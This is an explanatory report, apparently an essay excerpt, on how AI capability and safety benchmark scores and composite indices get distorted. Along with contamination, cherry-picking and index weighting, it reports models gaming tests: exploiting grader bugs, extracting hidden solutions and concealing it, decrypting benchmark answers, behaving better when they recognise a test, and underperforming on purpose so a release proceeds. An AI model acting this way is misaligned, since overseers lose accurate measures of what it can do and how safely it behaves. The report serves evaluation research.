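Training on the answers helps most on faulty tasks. Even a highly capable model can't deduce an arbitrary function name, but it may recall the name if it saw the original repair in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its benchmark score. For one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly noted that a later version of the software had that parameter.

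The company then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce original repairs or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number, and included the line numbers of the change. This is strong evidence that the models had seen the material, but not that anyone trained on it deliberately, and it doesn't establish how many points each model gained.

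OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

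The two audits found that some hidden tests reject correct repairs and others accept incomplete ones. By the lower count, 200 tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 73%. A model with 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. It may have guessed some unstated requirements correctly, but those passes are poor evidence of programming skill.

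Outsiders can rarely run such audits, so they have to rely on indirect signs. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, developers may be training on it. The test may also be too easy. New questions of the same difficulty would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had memorised the old answers would score lower on the new questions.

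### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can also raise its score by testing ten versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result. Every test result contains some random error, so the highest of the ten will usually have been helped by luck.

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. The votes produce a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. A few large companies could do this and keep poor results off the public ranking. To see how much chance matters, the researchers entered the same model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, under two names. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. (Several of the researchers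 worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.)

A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a *standard error*, or typical random error, of about 6 points. By a rough calculation, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high on average. That could move it up several places near the top of a crowded ranking.

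LMArena disputed the paper's simulations and said that a company that chooses to submit more versions isn't treating its rivals unfairly. It also defended private testing as a way for developers to find the version people prefer. This defense is partly right, because versions usually differ in quality and the winner is probably better than average. If the true quality of ten versions has a standard deviation of 2 points and the test has a standard error of 3, the best result will be about 5.5 points above the average, of which 1.7 points are real improvement and 3.8 are luck. If the winner were tested again, its score would on average be only 1.7 points above the average version's.

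Developers who test models often on Chatbot Arena also get more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with public weights had together received less than a third. When the researchers added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They took this as a sign that a developer could fit a model to the Arena without making it generally better.

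Meta also advertised Llama 4 with a rating earned by a different version from the one people could download. The rating of 1,417, which put the model second on LMArena, belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy didn't match what it expected from developers, and changed its rules. No statistical check on the votes could have caught the substitution, because users really had preferred the experimental version's answers, so LMArena had to compare the tested model with the released one.

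### Choosing the harness and the results to report

ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions and measures how well they work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) on the day OpenAI launched the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long game.

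Both figures are genuine, and a customer who uses OpenAI's software may well benefit from those features. The foundation treats only the first figure as comparable with other models' scores. But OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which fits only the second. The change of harness would add 3.7 points to a composite that gave this test a 10% weight. When Artificial Analysis published version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, only three points separated the first model from the fourth.

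A company can distort a comparison more easily when it also chooses which of its rival's scores to report. In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini had reasoned through each question 32 times, while GPT-4 had given one answer after seeing five examples. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also compared the models under matching conditions. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both made 32 attempts, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both were given five examples.

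A developer can raise a composite score without changing the tests by leaving out weak results. Suppose a model scores 42, 48, 52, 55, 58, 62, 65, 68, 73 and 77 on ten tests, an average of 60. If the developer doesn't publish the three lowest scores, the average rises to 65.4. Artificial Analysis prevents this by running every test itself, but an index that collects developers' published scores can't prevent it.

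A latent-ability index such as Epoch AI's is only partly immune to selective reporting. It adjusts for the difficulty of each test, so leaving out a hard test doesn't automatically raise a model's estimated ability. But a developer can still raise the estimate by withholding results from tests on which the model did worse than its other results would predict.

### When the model does the cheating

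A model can also find shortcuts that its developers didn't intend. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding results that a program can check, and a model that uses a hidden answer or a loophole in the checker earns the same reward as one that does the work honestly. Models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on one benchmark.

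The evaluator then has to decide how to count the shortcuts, and that decision can affect the result more than everything else in the measurement. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

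METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depends on how attempts that involved cheating are treated. The strictest treatment gave 11.3 hours, an intermediate one about 71 hours, and the most lenient over 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates reliable, partly because of the cheating and partly because only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

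Counting every shortcut as a failure makes sense for a composite meant to measure useful work, but it can understate what a model could do. A model that copies the answer might have solved the task honestly if the answer hadn't been available. The fairest remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task.

A model with web access can find a benchmark's answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a public web-research benchmark and decrypted the answers. Answers to such benchmarks also leak into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can come across them by accident while searching. Removing the benchmark from the training data doesn't prevent either problem.

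Newer tests have loopholes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known flaws, raised its target score so that an honest solution would be hard to find, and ran Claude Fable 5.2 on it. The model tuned its solution to the test cases and did much of the work outside the part of the program that the test measured. Exploiting one such task would barely change a model's Intelligence Index score, but a trick that works on ten could add 1.5 points.

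### Models that recognise a safety test

A safety test is supposed to show how a model behaves in ordinary use, which is difficult if the model can tell it is being tested. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its safety tests and, when it did, "would generally behave unusually well". The model remarked on being tested, or refused to continue, about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, bad behaviour increased in some cases. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

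Later models show more signs of test awareness. Anthropic reported in its system card, the safety report it published, that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour, so readers can't correct the safety results for it. OpenAI also saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

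Models can start reasoning this way without being trained to. OpenAI found that, in o3 and newer models, such reasoning increased during training meant only to improve capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their safety results, according to a summary by bharadwaj.

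A small experiment by peralice suggests how large the effect can be. She put models in an environment that tempted them to take a shortcut, and in some runs she added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Anyone comparing the two models with the sentence included would conclude that the newer one was far more honest, but the gap between them was 46 percentage points with the sentence and 23 without it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the environment was artificial.

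Models do not always behave better in tests than in real use, so evaluators cannot treat a safety score as an upper limit. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on a test of whether agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks, and on similar decisions in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

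Success depended on which test the model thought it was taking. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, perhaps because a model ought to ignore a planted warning. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being evaluated, which alone did not change the results significantly. Naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The researchers matched the test and the real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

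Models that recognize they are being tested can also distort the results of dangerous-capability tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie decisions about release and safeguards to such tests. If a model does badly on purpose, it can look safer on a risk index than it is, and a company may apply weaker safeguards than it should. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw Meta's Muse Spark deliberately underperform so that its release would go ahead.

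An index maker therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the distortion varies with the model and the test and can go in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still uses fixed tests to compare models and catch deterioration, but newer models are better at spotting synthetic data and inconsistent tool results. This makes an upward trend in a safety score hard to interpret, since later models may recognize a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

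Evaluators can make a test harder for a model to recognize by basing it on real situations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes taking recent conversations with an existing model, removing personal details, and having the new model continue them. For agents, the evaluator still has to simulate the files and programs they would use, and Infobae notes that inconsistencies in the simulation can reveal that it is a test.

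### What combining tests protects against

A composite does offer some protection, and against luck it works well. Suppose an index averages nine equally weighted tests, each with a standard error of 3 points, and that the errors are independent. The composite's standard error is

3 / √9 = 1

If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the versions' true level. This would add 4.6 points on a single test but only 1.5 on the composite, which has a smaller standard error.

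| Private versions tested | Average gain on one test | Average gain on the composite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The advantage from luck grows slowly with the number of versions tested, so a company that tests a hundred gets less than twice the advantage of one that tests ten. Averaging across components reduces random error, but slightly less when the weights are unequal. With the weights in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, ten independent components would reduce random error about as much as 8.7 equally weighted ones. Even with this protection, a gain of 1.5 points is enough to reverse the order of two close rivals, so this kind of selection can overturn a small lead on a composite.

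Averaging also limits what a developer can gain from one leaked test. If nine tests are weighted equally, an unearned 18 points on one of them adds only 2 points to the composite. To gain more, the developer would have to compromise several tests.

The protection fails when several tests go wrong together. If the errors on any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, because the same program grades them or they favour the same style of answer, the composite's standard error rises to

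3 × √(1/9 + 8/9 × 0.5) = 2.2

and the best of ten versions gains 3.4 points. Adding more tests with the same correlation can't bring the standard error below 2.1, however many there are.

Shared flaws that push scores in one direction are worse, because averaging doesn't cancel them out. If a loophole in the harness adds 6 points to every test, the composite rises by 6. If leaked training material adds 10 points on six of the nine tests, the composite rises by 6.7. If a test is listed twice, its flaws count twice. Safety indices are particularly exposed to shared flaws, since a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others.

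Private tests deal with the most obvious leaks. Artificial Analysis raised their share of its index from 40% to 45% in version 4.3, giving "to prevent gaming" as a reason. But a developer can still practise on similar tasks, enter its best version or choose a favourable harness if the rules allow. Private questions also pass through the developer's servers when the evaluator uses them to reach a model, so the evaluator depends on the developer's promise not to keep the questions.

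Evaluators can check more directly for exposure to test questions by writing new ones after the model's training ends. Suppose a model scores 80% on an old set and 65% on a new one, while models that never saw the old set do equally well on both. The 15-point gap is then a reasonable estimate of how much exposure raised the model's score. If a developer privately tested several versions and chose the one with the highest score, retesting that version on new questions also removes most of the luck from its result.

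Writing new questions can be expensive, especially for the hardest safety tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the test would need a supply of them.

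## What an AI safety score adds together

A model that does well on a coding test usually does well on a science test too, so the average of the two scores gives some indication of its general capability. There is less reason to expect a model that does well on one safety test to do well on another. For example, a model may refuse to help with a poisoning but still lie to its user. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) traces the use of a single score to capability benchmarking, which aims to find the highest performer, whereas safety benchmarks are supposed to help reduce risk.

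### Inside the Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index is a plain average of six tests. Lower scores are safer.

| Test | What raises a model's score | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Answering expert virology questions that could help someone do harm | Dangerous ability, but only indirectly |
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to malicious requests or planted instructions | Resistance to attack |
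| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Stating more or less confidence than its accuracy justifies | Calibration |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | Willingness to misbehave |
| Machiavelli | Deceiving others in text-based games | Willingness to misbehave |
| TextQuests Harm | Doing needless harm in text adventures | Willingness to misbehave |

The virology test is the hardest to classify because its published descriptions differ. The Center for AI Safety says it measures how useful a model is at answering dual-use questions, which are relevant to both legitimate research and weapons work. The Future of Life Institute says it measures how often models refuse. Since lower scores are safer, the score must be the share of questions that a model doesn't refuse. It therefore doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

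The institute copied these results from the center's dashboard on 15 May 2026:

| Model | Virology | Attacks | Calibration | Lying | Deception in games | Harm in games | Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43.9 | 90.1 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
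| GLM 5.1 | 98.4 | 75.8 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 99.5 | – | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 68.0 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0 | 90.9 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points, and about 7 of those come from the virology test. On the other five tests the two models are nearly tied, averaging 33.3 and 33.9. If the calibration test were also removed, GPT-5.5 would lead, 32.0 to 34.6. A reader worried mainly about lying and hijacked agents would have reason to prefer GPT-5.5, while one worried mainly about biological weapons would prefer Opus.

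Grok 4.3 came third, even though it was almost as easy to attack as the two worst models, because it refused more than half of the virology questions and did very little harm in the text adventures.

The six tests have equal weights, but some affect the Risk Index much more than others. Scores on the virology test range from 42 to 100, while scores for deception in games range only from 52 to 66. Judging by how closely each test moves with the total, the virology test accounts for about 30% of the variation in the index among the seven models with all six results. The two game tests together carry a third of the weight but account for only about 6% of the variation.

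Qwen has no result for attacks, so its published index score of 56.3, which puts it fifth, is the average of its other five results. It would have scored 53.9 and come fourth if it had matched the best model on attacks, or 62.1 and come seventh if it had matched the worst. These results aren't enough to determine its rank.

### What the average means

A natural reading of a risk score is that it estimates how much harm a model will do. For each kind of failure, that depends on how often the situation arises (f), how often the model fails in it (r) and how much harm a failure causes (h):

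expected harm = f₁r₁h₁ + f₂r₂h₂ + … + f₆r₆h₆

The tests provide, at best, the six values of r. Their plain average is proportional to expected harm only if f × h is the same for every test. Probably no one believes that helping someone with a dangerous virus matters only as much, after adjusting for how often each happens, as whatever a theft in a text adventure represents.

Calibration doesn't fit the formula, because calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, not how often it fails. A point of calibration error and a point of attack success rate are therefore different units, even though both scales run from 0 to 100. Overconfidence can still lead to harm, for example when a doctor trusts a confident wrong answer.

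Adding is also wrong for some pairs of measures. To help with a weapon, a model must be willing to answer and able to answer correctly, so a score should multiply the two rates. Suppose model A answers 40% of dangerous questions and gets 80% of those answers right, while model B answers all of them and gets 20% right. Adding the percentages gives both models 120, but A answers 32% of the dangerous questions correctly and B answers 20%.

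| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 40% | 100% |
| Is right when it answers | 80% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 60% |
| Gives a correct dangerous answer | 32% | 20% |

The average doesn't distinguish the models, and a refusal test would rate B as more dangerous, even though A gives more correct dangerous answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests in its own safeguard tests may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

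Reporting ability and refusal separately avoids the problem. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* does this for biology. Four models outperformed human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. On a separate test of harmful biological questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. The worrying models are both highly capable and willing to answer, and readers can identify them only if both results are available for each model.

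Even the score for attacks depends on a choice by the evaluator. The test grew out of a competition in the spring of 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents built on 22 models. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, a single attempt from the resulting set of attacks produced a violation in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and after ten attempts nearly every attack had worked. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

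1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one attack attempt succeeds 20% of the time against the strongest model and 60% against the weakest, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89% for the strongest and almost 100% for the weakest. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 11. Allowing ten attempts therefore reduces this test's influence on the average, but the ten-attempt figure is more realistic if an attacker can keep trying.

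### Safety tests that measure capability

A safety score can also improve because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the practice of presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, and the Risk Index partly grew out of their argument.

The researchers collected results on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and standardised each one. They used the first principal component of those results as each model's capability score. For 26 chat models, this component accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, after reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

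The paper treated a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and scores on the math sections of two American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%.

Two common tests of alignment with human preferences did badly by this standard. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a language model, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena ratings had a 62.1% correlation. The correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A developer could therefore expect to raise its "alignment" result just by training a larger model. This isn't very surprising, because people prefer answers that are correct and well written.

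The evidence is firmer for MT-Bench than for the Arena. If the 26 models are treated as a random sample, the margin of error for MT-Bench's correlation of 78.7% runs from about 57% to 90%, all above the 40% line. For the Arena's 62.1%, it runs from about 31% to 81%, so the true correlation could be below the line. The models ranged in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B. As with Epoch AI's data, such a wide range raises the correlations, which might be lower among leading models.

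Some researchers defend alignment as a separate goal because it concerns what a model aims at, not what it can do. Ren and colleagues reply that even if this distinction is real, the standard tests don't capture it. They also concede that capability and safety are sometimes linked, since a more capable model causes fewer accidents but could do more damage if misused. A high correlation between capability and safety scores therefore doesn't prove that a safety test is useless. If stronger models do make fewer dangerous mistakes, a good test of such mistakes should show it. But the correlation does mean that a developer can't attribute the improvement to special work on safety.

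A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good either, as the paper acknowledges. A list of random numbers would have almost no correlation with capability.

The Future of Life Institute cites this work to explain why it uses the Risk Index, saying the six tests measure traits that "do not automatically improve with model size or training compute". Some independent evidence supports this. The organisers of the 2025 attack competition found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and Gemini 3 Pro, which led the center's capability rankings at launch, came ninth on risk.

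The calibration test is more doubtful. Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence. If it gets 10% of the exam questions right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 80 points. If a later version gets 50% right with the same confidence, the gap falls to 40 points. Its Risk Index score improves by 6.7 points only because it answers more questions correctly. The center could check how much this matters by comparing models with similar accuracy.

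### How far safety tests agree

In December 2026, Gray Swan, the security company that organised the attack competition, launched a broader set of comparisons called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. It covers 17 tests, 12 of them introduced with the chip maker Nvidia, in areas such as cybersecurity, data protection and bias. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models with public weights fared worst.

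Safety test results vary widely between models. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often models reward hack, which means raising a score without doing the task, across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the material a model reads, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

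Google's good result on stopping injections and its bad result on stopping reward hacking come from different models, Gemini 4 Argon and the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model in these reports has a result for both tests, so the figures can't show whether models that do well on one also do well on the other. The reports mention no overall score. Publishing the results separately is probably wise, because rates on a single test range from about 2% to 94%.

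The evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its experts in June 2026 allows a better comparison. It includes scores for the same eight models on the Risk Index and three other composites. HELM Safety, from Stanford, averages five tests of harmful output. AIR-Bench, also hosted by Stanford, measures how often a model refuses 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies. TrustLLM averages six qualities, including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. A higher score is better on all three.

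| Model | Risk Index (lower is safer) | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 56.3 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
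| Mistral Large 3 | 69.3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Opus ranks safest on two of the four composites, Qwen ranks safest on HELM Safety, and GLM ranks safest on AIR-Bench. The rank correlations between pairs of composites run from 0.47 to 0.77. Much of that agreement comes from Mistral, which ranks last on all four. Without it, the correlations fall to between 0.20 and 0.65. These composites clearly can't substitute for one another, though eight models are too few to give precise figures.

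GLM 5.1 refused 94% of the requests in AIR-Bench, the best result of any model, but only 1.6% of the dangerous virology questions. The AIR-Bench requests plainly violate policy, while an expert question about a virus can look like ordinary science, so a filter that catches the first kind may miss the second. GLM 5.1 also scored 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that tests the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which suggests that it refuses some innocent requests. AIR-Bench can't detect this, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

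Some of the disagreement is probably error. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias in HELM Safety. Guessing would get about a third of the questions right, so the likely cause is the format of Gemini's answers, which HELM marks by exact match. Gemini's published average of 0.87 is correct only if BBQ is left out, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. Mistral's 0.14 on BBQ is also well below guessing, but it counts towards Mistral's average. Leaving it out would raise that average from 0.67 to 0.81, level with GLM. Gemini's overall result on AIR-Bench (0.77) is lower than all four of its category results (0.81 to 0.85), so at least one of those numbers seems to be wrong.

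### From 37 indicators to one grade

All four of these composites are components of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. For the July 2026 edition, they used documents published up to 3 June, news reports and a 35-question survey.

Each of the seven experts reads the evidence for the domains in their field and gives every company one letter grade per domain, from A+ to F. The experts don't score individual indicators, and they decide for themselves how much each one matters. The grading sheets describe what each letter means. In risk assessment, for instance, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

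The institute then turns the letters into numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A− and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C | D− | F |
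| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

Because the domains count equally, an indicator counts for less when its domain contains more indicators. If an expert weights the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four in existential safety makes up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten in information sharing less than 2%. So a company's strategy for preventing a catastrophe counts two and a half times as much as whether it publishes the instructions it gives its models. That difference seems defensible, but it results from how the indicators are grouped rather than from a stated weight.

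Each number on the scale is the lowest score that earns its letter, so the institute always rounds overall scores down. A C+ requires 2.3, so OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C when its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions. The July report has 2.28 as a C+ in one sentence, but its tables show a C. Not every expert grades every domain, but even if all seven did, about three one-step changes in their grades, such as from C to C+, would bring OpenAI back to a C+.

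Rounding to the nearest letter would give quite different headlines:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

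News reports led with the fact that no company scored above a C+ and three failed. Under the other convention, the best grade would be a B− and only Mistral would fail. Rounding down is acceptable, but the numeric scores are a better guide than the letter grades.

### Published practice and measured behaviour

Most of the index concerns what companies do and disclose, and only the four benchmark composites measure model behaviour directly. If an expert weighted the nine indicators of current harms equally, the four composites would make up about 7% of the overall score, and the Risk Index alone about 2%.

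Grading a company's practices is useful because its rules for testing and releasing models also affect its next model, while a benchmark covers only one it has already released. The Future of Life Institute found, for example, that OpenAI completed its external safety tests only after broad use of the model inside the company, which no test of the finished model could reveal. It also found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, an experiment on whether AI makes people better at causing harm, for the flagship model it assessed.

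But the institute depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. It acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that tests carefully but says nothing about it would get a low grade. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh after it stopped answering. Answering may raise a grade, because the experts use the answers as evidence and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. But the ranking doesn't prove this, since companies with better practices also have more to report. Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which didn't, are only 0.01 points apart.

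A company's safety practices can differ sharply from its model's behaviour in tests. Alibaba's Qwen had the best result on HELM Safety, but Alibaba got an F for risk assessment because it gave the experts almost nothing to assess. Grok had the third-best score on the Risk Index, yet xAI got an F for current harms. The experts criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children and to "undress" photographs of real people. None of the Risk Index's six tests covers images, so both results can be accurate. DeepSeek's model did worse than Grok on the Risk Index, but the company got a higher grade for current harms, a D−.

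The grades don't describe any one model either. For xAI, the institute used Grok 4.1 for risk assessment, Grok 4.2 for safeguards and Grok 4.3 for the benchmarks. Meta's Muse Spark had no result on any of the four safety composites, so its D− for current harms is based on the remaining indicators, including a jury's finding against Meta over child safety.

### Objections to the grades

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It said that businesses using its models decide how to adapt and deploy them, and can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral also sees a danger in letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

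The institute explains in its grading sheets that anyone who has a model's full weights can remove its safeguards, so it marks companies down for releasing the weights of their best models without protection against tampering. It also gives some credit for open weights because they let users run a model privately.

Mistral's objection to the benchmarks is reasonable but explains little of its grade. The benchmarks test a model without the controls that a business might add, though someone who wants to misuse the model won't add any. The indicator on tampering is one of nine in its domain, so if all nine count equally, a perfect mark on it would add at most 0.08 to Mistral's score of 0.33 and leave it in last place. Z.ai also releases the weights of its best model, and it scored 0.88. Mistral could do most of what the institute asks, such as publishing a safety framework and setting up a clear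 governance structure, and still release its weights.

Axios raises a different concern: the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its experts share its worries. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the experts disagreed or recalculate the results without the strictest experts' grades. But outsiders can read the evidence and grade the companies themselves.

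Strict experts would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the order. The choice of domains can have a similar effect. Existential safety, which the institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address, makes up a sixth of the score, and no company got more than a D+ for it. Without that domain, Anthropic would score about 2.9, a B−, and OpenAI about 2.4, a C+, but the top four companies would stay in the same order. A reader who doubts the institute's view of catastrophic risk therefore has more reason to discount the low grades than the ranking at the top.

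## What the score leaves out

A composite score reflects only what its components measure, so any other risk or ability has a weight of zero. That is why the sexualised images people made with Grok didn't affect its Risk Index score.

Readers also can't tell from the total whether a test was too small to reveal a rare failure, whether its conditions differed from those in which people use the model, or whether some models have no result on it.

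### Risks that no test covers

For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, researchers reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk they look for:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, using prepared prompts or situations | 170 |
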